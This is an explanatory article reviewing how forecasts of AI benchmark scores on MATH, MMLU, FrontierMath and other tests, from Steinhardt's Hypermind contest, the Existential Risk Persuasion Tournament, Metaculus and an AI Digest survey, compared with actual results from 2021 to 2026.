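# How forecasts of AI benchmark scores compared with what happened

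## The 2021 forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them over time. The state of the art is the best score any system has achieved on a benchmark by a given date. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates strong systems from one another. This can happen quickly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that the top systems passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year. On SuperGLUE, its harder successor, they had essentially matched human performance about a year after release. MATH, a 2021 set of high-school competition problems that require a worked-out answer, has since become saturated too. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*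 (Barnett, 2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score before 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. By May 2026, a newsletter in *AI in math*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks".

A forecast of a benchmark score on a given date can later be checked against the actual score. A useful forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible scores, which forecasters usually describe by its percentiles. For instance, the forecaster puts 95% of the probability below the 95th percentile. The 50th percentile, or median, serves as the single best guess, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, and about nine in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will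 contain the true value.

Forecasters who earn money by looking confident will overstate their confidence. Contests therefore tend to pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. One example is the quadratic rule, which gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if an event happens and p² if it does not, where p is the stated probability. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. In general, for a believed probability q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome would instead reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating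 100%.

### The contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley who had helped build both MATH and MMLU, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilistic forecasts. Participants had until the end of September to forecast the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four dates, with more money for the later ones.

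A forecasting question's resolution, the official outcome against which forecasts are scored, depends on rules written in advance. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the rules for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. A result counted if it appeared by the question's date in a published paper or through a company's official channel, even if the company kept the model private. For MATH, a model could train on anything except the test set, and Steinhardt would decide doubtful cases. The MMLU rules excluded any model trained specifically on MMLU data.

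MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Hendrycks and colleagues found that online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and they estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%, and a smaller model called UnifiedQA scored 48.9%.

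The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 consists of short videos of people doing simple things with everyday objects, and the system has to name the action. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness by having the system sort small photographs into ten classes after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it.

MATH looked like the hardest of the four benchmarks. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. They gave 20 of them to each of six university students, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics solved 8 (40%), and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). The best language model scored 6.9%.

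Model size seemed to help very little. When Hendrycks and colleagues made their model 15 times larger, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9%. They calculated that on this trend a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, whereas GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹. At 1.5 points for each fifteenfold increase, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 22 more increases, and 15²² times 1.5 billion is roughly 10³⁵. They concluded that scale alone would not be enough and that large gains would need new algorithms.

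Against that background, the Hypermind crowd made rather bold forecasts for MATH, with medians of 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the numbers were so high. Steinhardt wrote at the time that a system that solved half the problems would be impressive, and said of the implied path to 80% by about 2028, "This still just seems wild to me". Steinhardt was not sure that a personal forecast range for 2025 would have included 50%, even at the top end.

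### The first-year results

The first date came on 30 June 2022. The crowd's medians and the outcomes were as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

In one year the MATH score came within two points of the forecast for 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, in the far tails of its distributions. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that forecasters had thought even a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The two vision results fell towards the edges of their distributions, but the crowd had given those regions some real probability.

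If the forecasters were calibrated and the four questions independent, two of the four results would fall outside the 90% intervals about 5% of the time. But the questions were not independent, because MATH and MMLU both measure large language models, and whatever improves such models is likely to raise both scores. The two misses are therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than two independent misses would be. Steinhardt also concluded from the last row of the table that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties such as robustness lagged. The numbers are consistent with this, but a shortfall of 3.8 points on one benchmark, within the forecasters' interval, is weak evidence for it.

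The forecast for MMLU missed by less than the forecast for MATH. The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) at the end of March, three months before the deadline. DeepMind reported a score of 67.6%, already above the 63.4% that the crowd expected for June 2023. Cotra and Piper measure from GPT-3's 44%, which makes the expected gain 13 points and the actual gain nearly 24. Measured from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the expected gain was 8 points and the actual gain almost 19. Either way, progress was about twice as fast as forecast.

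The MATH result, by contrast, arrived on the last possible day, 30 June 2022, when Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%. Steinhardt understood the timing to be pure coincidence. The announcement listed the previous published best as 6.9%, the same figure as in 2021 (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022). If Google had waited one more day, the official result would presumably have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have counted as an overestimate. The underlying error would instead have shown up in the next round, against a forecast of 21%. A single announcement can therefore decide whether forecasters appear too cautious or too bold in a given year, which affects how much can be concluded from one round.

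### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that Google had introduced in April 2022. Google's researchers trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and of web pages containing mathematical notation. Dyer and Gur-Ari stressed that the Minerva team took care to keep the symbols and formatting that carry a formula's meaning, which standard procedures for cleaning web text often strip out.

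The researchers used two further techniques when the model answered questions. With chain-of-thought prompting, they included several worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps before giving an answer. With majority voting, they sampled many solutions to the same problem and took the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach many different answers.

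*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the announcement, reports that PaLM scored 8.8% without the extra mathematical training and 33.6% with it. Majority voting added the remaining 16.7 points. Size contributed much less. Steinhardt estimated that the 540-billion-parameter Minerva scored about 7 points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version. The paper also reports a score of 19.1% for davinci-002, a general-purpose model that OpenAI already offered to the public. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was therefore too low even for a model without Google's special training, although nobody had published the davinci-002 score before the deadline.

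Hendrycks and colleagues had said that enlarging existing models would not be enough for MATH without new methods. This held up fairly well, since most of the gain came from data and methods. But it did not follow that progress would be slow. New methods arrived within 16 months, and a model with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters passed the 40% mark, though the old trend had implied that this would take 10³⁵. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried one of those methods without success. When they had their 1.5-billion-parameter model write out a full solution before answering, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, apparently because early mistakes threw off the later steps. They added that the approach might work once models became more reliable.

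Some MATH problems are on the web, so Google's team checked whether Minerva had memorized the answers. They took 100 problems that the model had solved with the strongest majorities, searched the training data for similar text and read the 250 closest matches by hand, finding none of the problems. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers in them, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. Automatic grading also cannot detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. From a sample of 100 questions, the team estimated that 8% of correct answers involved such reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The samples are small, and the team ran these checks on the 62-billion-parameter version, not on the larger model that set the record. Still, no plausible correction of this size would bring Minerva's score of 50.3% close to the forecast of 12.7%.

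### Whether the forecasters were simply poor

The contest results may mostly reflect the particular forecasters and their working conditions, and be weak evidence of how predictable AI progress was. Steinhardt took this possibility seriously. With 60 to 70 participants, by Steinhardt's count, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date, which would not pay for many hours of research. Cotra and Piper call the participants superforecasters, a term for generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy, but as far as Eli Lifland, a participant, could tell, anyone could enter. Steinhardt later conceded that these forecasters seemed not to be especially good at AI questions, or else were not trying hard enough.

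Hypermind's interface also let forecasters enter only certain shapes of distribution, and on some questions it capped the standard deviation, which limited how widely they could spread a forecast. A forecaster might think that the MATH score would probably rise slightly, to about 12%, with a small chance that some new technique would send it far higher. Expressing that takes a narrow hump with a long, thin tail to the right, which forecasters could not enter. Lifland complained about the limits in 2021, well before the results were in, and the notes on Lifland's MMLU forecast contain the line "Why is the max SD so low???"

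This objection applies to the intervals but hardly to the medians. The cap limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability, but they could still have centred a forecast on 30% instead of 12.7%. Lifland's own estimates suggest that the cap affected the intervals unevenly. Lifland thought that, with a freer interface, there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's 90% interval. On MATH, Lifland had not used the full width that Hypermind allowed, and considered it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile regardless. It therefore seems fair to give the MMLU miss less weight as evidence of overconfidence, and the MATH miss about as much weight as before.

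Lifland's forecast also helps in judging the quality of the crowd. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (Lifland, 2022) reports that Lifland ranked first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting tournament, and ninth on that of Metaculus. Lifland had published predictions for Steinhardt's questions, with reasons, and expected slower progress than the crowd did on both MATH and MMLU. Both predictions missed badly, but Lifland still finished 70th of the 146 forecasters ranked for 2022, slightly above the middle, so few of the others can have done much better.

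As a second check, Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a special interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group earned a high hourly rate and used a different program, which placed no limits on the shape of the distribution. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, which means the group had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score four years later. Despite the better pay and the better tool, its median for 2026 was below the crowd's median for 2025.

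Neither check is perfect. Samotsvety did not forecast 2022, so Steinhardt was extrapolating, though safely, when he claimed that Minerva's score would have been even further out in their tail for that year. Lifland is also a member of Samotsvety, so the two checks may reflect similar thinking. They do show that the error was not limited to underpaid amateurs using a bad web form.

A stronger criticism is that careful forecasters had evidence for wide distributions and did not use it. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that only a couple of models had been tried on MATH when the contest opened, so a score of 6.9% was weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Evans thought that even a score of 80% on MATH should have received more than a 5% chance, though he admitted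 that this was hindsight. Lifland similarly blamed too little weight on how fast scores on new language benchmarks usually rise, and on the easy improvements that the rush of interest after GPT-3 was bound to uncover. The MMLU paper gave GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples of such rapid progress on its first page. Chain-of-thought prompting came into wide use only with PaLM, months after the forecasts closed, so forecasters could hardly have named the cause of the jump, but they could have given a large jump a higher probability.

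### What machine-learning researchers expected

Steinhardt also argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the crowd. The contest did not test this claim, because it compared its participants' forecasts with four outcomes and did not measure what researchers expected. Steinhardt said that no forecasts registered in advance existed to test it. Cotra and Piper later looked for some and found none apart from Steinhardt's own remarks.

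The inference has two steps. First, Steinhardt had called the crowd's MATH forecasts surprisingly high in 2021, and so had evidently expected less progress than the crowd did, but had not written down a number. Second, Steinhardt had the impression that most colleagues expected even less progress. Some of Steinhardt's students had a stronger version of this impression, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

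The MATH paper, written by researchers in the field, lends the argument some support. It said that if trends continued, bigger versions of existing models would not solve the benchmark "in the foreseeable future". But that statement is only about scale and gives no probability that new methods would appear. The argument's conclusion is plausible, but it is not a finding of the contest. To address this, Steinhardt invited researchers to register forecasts for June 2023 and registered his own, this time with percentiles. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH and MMLU results both fell within the expected range.

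## Later forecasts of the same two tests, 2022 to 2025

On 17 July 2022, after Minerva's jump on MATH, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the two test scores for 30 June 2023. The crowds on Hypermind and Metaculus forecast the same scores that summer. Their medians in July 2022 compare with the results as follows.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
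| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and it is consistent with Steinhardt's remark that the Metaculus forecast was close to his own. Steinhardt slightly overestimated the MATH result, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which fell at the 66th.

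Hypermind's forecast for MATH was reasonably accurate, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its forecast distribution. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, a month longer than Steinhardt, and he had already written publicly that their median looked too low. A model that matched Chinchilla in general and Minerva in science and mathematics would have scored 74.2% on MMLU with no further improvement. By October 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%.

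One participant, commenting under *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, thought that Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than others, and that the site may have lowered their forecasts by displaying the current score. The participant also wondered whether the crowd's figure still included forecasts entered in 2021 and never updated. If so, some of the miss came from Hypermind's method of combining forecasts rather than from what its active forecasters believed.

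### Steinhardt's reasoning about MATH

Steinhardt had published his reasons along with his numbers, after an hour's discussion with his research group, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his forecasts. He listed possible sources of improvement over Minerva and roughly how many percentage points each would add. A year later he estimated how much each had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Estimate in 2022, in points | Estimate in 2023, in points |
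|---|---|---|
| Choosing among sampled solutions better than by majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | About 10, but disqualified |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1, because the new model had less |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

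He did not expect all of these to happen. He thought that if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva, the median gain would be 21 points, bringing the score to 71%.

He also reached 71% by extrapolating past trends. He calculated that MATH scores had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and a year at that rate would have taken them to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate.

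He also estimated the chance that nobody would make any progress. He counted six language-model papers since the start of 2019 that had set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a steady average rate λ, the chance of none in a given year is e^−λ, and e^−1.7 is 18%. For papers specifically on mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. The chance of neither kind of paper appearing would be 6% if the two were independent. He doubted they were, and thought some new papers might not test on MATH, so he raised his estimate to 12%.

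Based on these considerations, he arrived at a median forecast of 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%, but his original 71% was closer to the result.

The 69.6% came from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. The researchers had the model write solutions to MATH's training problems, then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They meant only to teach it a tidy step-by-step format. Steinhardt suspected that this training also raised accuracy considerably, because a similar procedure had earlier raised another model's score from 74% to 82% on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems.

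Steinhardt judged his own reasoning "good but not great". He had identified most of the sources, but he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects than the one it replaces. OpenAI, for example, used 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

Steinhardt chose the numbers in the table's right-hand column when he already knew the total, and OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4's training for anyone to check them. The contributions that counted add up to 18 points, while the score rose by 19.3. The numbers show only that his list can account for the result.

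Steinhardt's MMLU forecast was right partly because he used a debatable starting point. Scores had risen by about 1.2 points a month, and he expected three-quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points over the year. Adding this to the official record of 67.5% gives 78.3%. Steinhardt instead added it to 74.2%, the estimated score of a model combining Chinchilla and Minerva, and got 85%. Nobody had built that model, and he gave only a 65% chance that anyone would. The higher start brought his forecast closer to the result, but a rise from 67.5% to 74.2% would itself have been part of the year's progress. His expectation that most of the gain would come from general scaling was better supported, since GPT-4 set the record with five example questions in its prompt and no special training for the test.

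### How the rules affected the results

The same OpenAI paper reported a higher MATH score. OpenAI had also trained a second model to judge solutions, and using it to help choose among sampled solutions added about ten points. Steinhardt excluded this result because OpenAI had trained the system on data that the question did not allow. If he had counted it, the score of about 80% would have fallen near the 70th percentile of his forecast instead of the 41st, and he would have slightly underestimated progress instead of slightly overestimating it.

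In August 2023 a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. Another commenter replied that such results did not count. Many competition problems have an answer between 0 and 999, so a short program can try every possibility, and the score then measures the ability to write that program. The students who took the test for the original paper also had no calculators. The same commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

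Others objected that the written question did not contain this ban, and that a forecast meant to track what AI can do should count the tools that AI systems use. Both positions are reasonable, but forecasters need to know in advance which one applies. The commenter who defended the ban traced it to a comment from early 2022 under a different Metaculus question. Steinhardt, who was to settle doubtful cases, had evidently not assumed it when he made his forecast. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* he treated calculators as a likely way to raise scores and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if at least one industry lab published a paper on mathematics. The gap between 69.6% and 84.3% is wider than the range of crowd medians for MATH that year.

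### Who forecast best

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a separate forecasting project from 2022. He ranked Hypermind last.

The 2023 ranking rests on only two questions. Steinhardt acknowledged this about his own record, and the same caution applies to the whole list. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only half the time would still get both right a quarter of the time. Steinhardt thought Hypermind did better than Metaculus on MATH, so Hypermind's last place depends on MMLU alone. He gave Metaculus a slight edge for first place, but the medians in the table above miss by the same total, 7.8 points each.

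The groups also did not work separately or under equal conditions. Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus forecast. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Google announced Minerva, so its crowd had an easier task than Hypermind's crowd of 2021.

The XPT asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt compared the groups' 2024 forecasts with Metaculus's forecasts for 2024 as of August 2023. The Metaculus forecasts implied a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. Ideally, all four would be 5%. This comparison is a sensible stopgap, but it assumes that the Metaculus forecasts were right.

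*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, draws a stronger conclusion from Steinhardt's results: by the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence does not support the claim about researchers, because the only baseline for the first year is Steinhardt's impression from hallway conversations. He suggested that researchers who register forecasts may be better informed than those who don't, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number. Either effect would make the researchers' calibration appear to improve even if it had not.

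### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT allows a better comparison between experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions under the same conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament was mostly about long-term danger from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. The institute included short-term questions, including those on benchmarks, partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

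The superforecasters' first-stage forecasts for MATH, made around July, were poor. Their 95th percentile was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had not taken Minerva into account, perhaps for lack of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of it. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a good deal. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt forecast at about that time.

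By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test on long reading passages. The last row is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

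| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A score can take so many values that the probability of any exact one is close to zero, so the first three rows make most sense as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. The MATH result then fell near the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th. One low probability does not show that a forecast was bad, but several together are stronger evidence. If the three benchmark questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see all three results land in the top 20.1% of the distribution, as the superforecasters did, less than 1% of the time, and in the top 43.5%, as the experts did, about 8% of the time. As in Steinhardt's contest, the questions were not independent,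 so the true chances are higher. The superforecasters very probably forecast scores that were too low, while the experts' benchmark forecasts are compatible with bad luck.

By these figures, both groups also did somewhat better than Steinhardt's stopgap had suggested. The MATH and MMLU results both fell well below the experts' 95th percentiles, and apparently just below the superforecasters', although Steinhardt had thought the experts were probably overconfident in the tails.

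The Olympiad row looks like the strongest evidence against the forecasters, but it is probably the least reliable. Forecasters were asked for the year in which an AI would win gold, so the question could be resolved by mid-2025 only if an AI had already won. If AI systems had failed that summer, the question would have stayed open, and the forecasters would not yet have received credit for their caution. The low probabilities were still poor forecasts, but averaging them with the benchmark questions exaggerates the bias.

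The experts were more accurate on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. One possible reason is that the experts' expectations of faster technical progress made their forecasts better than the superforecasters' on AI but worse on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts' better AI forecasts may reflect knowledge of the field, but four questions are too few to distinguish this from a general tendency of specialists to expect much from their own subject.

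The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This finding is a fair warning to forecasters in general, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks in particular and no reason to think that a straight line would have predicted these two tests well. As the institute notes, many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the mechanical rules are hard to beat on both. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3% for every later year. Steinhardt's July 2022 trend would have been about 15 points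 too high by June 2023 and would have passed 100% before the end of that year. In June 2022, before Minerva was announced, the published trend was flat at 6.9%.

### Metaculus on other AI questions

Metaculus's good results on MATH and MMLU look less typical beside its record on AI questions before 2023. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. The crowd expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the crowd's probabilities correct, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. But progress in AI affects many questions at once, and the figure rose to 25% when calculated from somewhat more cautious forecasts within the same crowd. Dillon called this weak and inconclusive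 evidence that the crowd expected too much progress.

On his 16 numeric questions, progress was faster than the crowd forecast in eight cases and slower in eight. Only two outcomes fell inside the crowd's middle 50% range, where about eight should have fallen, so the crowd was clearly overconfident. Some misses occurred because nobody had tried to improve a score, or because researchers had met a target but not submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

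Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd's forecasts on those 69 showed no bias overall, but they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Progress on benchmarks may well have been faster than progress elsewhere, although the other measures were rather poor proxies for AI progress. Some of the questions on computing power counted supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. The underestimates of benchmark scores agree with the results from Hypermind and the XPT.

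Metaculus defended its record in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), a review of 152 AI questions. On yes-or-no questions, the crowd's average quadratic penalty was 0.207, where always answering 50% gives 0.25. Critics had called this close to chance. The reviewers replied that some questions are uncertain by nature, and that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. On numeric questions, a version of the same penalty averaged over all possible thresholds was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. The crowd's forecasts were clearly informative, but an even spread is easy to beat, and the XPT's comparison with trends was a harder test.

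### MATH forecasts made years ahead

Barnett's question about the best MATH score before 2025 resolved at 94.8%, and the crowd's final median was 95%. This close match is almost no evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until it resolved on 1 January 2025, when the leading scores were already public. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are a fairer test.

| Forecaster and time | Forecast for | Median |
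|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, September 2021 | June 2025 | 52% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | June 2024 | 83% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | June 2025 | 88% |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | 2024 | 80% |

The record was already 94.8% six months before the June 2025 date and could only rise after that, so Hypermind's median was at least 42.8 points too low and Metaculus's at least 6.8. Metaculus's error looks small partly because a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low. Its forecasters expected the best system to fail on 12% of the test, and by the start of 2025 the best system failed on 5.2%. So Metaculus, the crowd that did best in 2023, also underestimated progress over the longer period, though by far less than the forecasters of 2021 had.

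Metaculus forecasters also expected high scores on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecasts were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. The second was higher than the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. GPT-4 scored 3.4 points below that estimate in 2023, which brought the test close to saturation. MATH was also close to saturation by the end of 2024, less than four years after its publication. By then the best score was above the 90% that an Olympiad gold medallist had scored on a sample of its problems.

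## Forecasts of harder tests for 2025 and 2026

When scores on MATH and MMLU neared the maximum, forecasters turned to harder tests. Some of their forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low. In 2026, most scores were again higher than forecast, though the size of the errors depends a good deal on how the tests changed in the meantime.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025, and 421 people responded. Two of the starting scores rose sharply while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

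| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
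| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The code a system starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, but a system can score above 1.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. SWE-bench Verified ended 7.1 points below its median forecast, while OSWorld and Cybench ended 12.6 and 20 points above theirs. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and about four in ten did. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all five benchmarks it was 81%, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. However, all the intervals for a given benchmark were checked against the same result, so the several hundred intervals cover only five outcomes.

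The FrontierMath median was close to the result because two errors roughly cancelled. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 24% and 40.7% figures are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI measured the first and Epoch AI measured the second. In Epoch AI's own tests of o3, the best score was 18.7%.

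Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some wrote that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic published the top result, in which its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks. The 20-point miss amounts to about eight tasks.

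On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies tune their models for this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably do not explain it, since they make up an estimated 5 to 10% of the test. But in Epoch AI's own runs, all models together had solved only 87% of the problems at least once, slightly less than the median respondent expected from a single system.

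These respondents were not typical of AI researchers or forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the field as a whole expected. A group that always expects rapid progress will also seem accurate in a year when progress is rapid.

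The survey allows a partial check on that last worry. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cotra, who came third, overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Forecasts for 2025 that were too high

Other forecasters overestimated FrontierMath scores. In early 2025, the median on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with an interquartile range of 52% to 78.5%. The result was 25 points below that median and well outside the range. Only 15 people had forecast by early 2025, and the estimate later fell to 42.4%. A separate group of ten Metaculus forecasters expected a score of 1.45 on RE-Bench, but the result was 1.13.

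The reviewer who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had made the same mistake on FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was not unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that mastered both would score about 75%. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model could solve it. He also thought he had read too much into o3's sudden jump. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, read too little into it. At one point they put 57% on a score below 35%, and only 9% on the range that contained the result.

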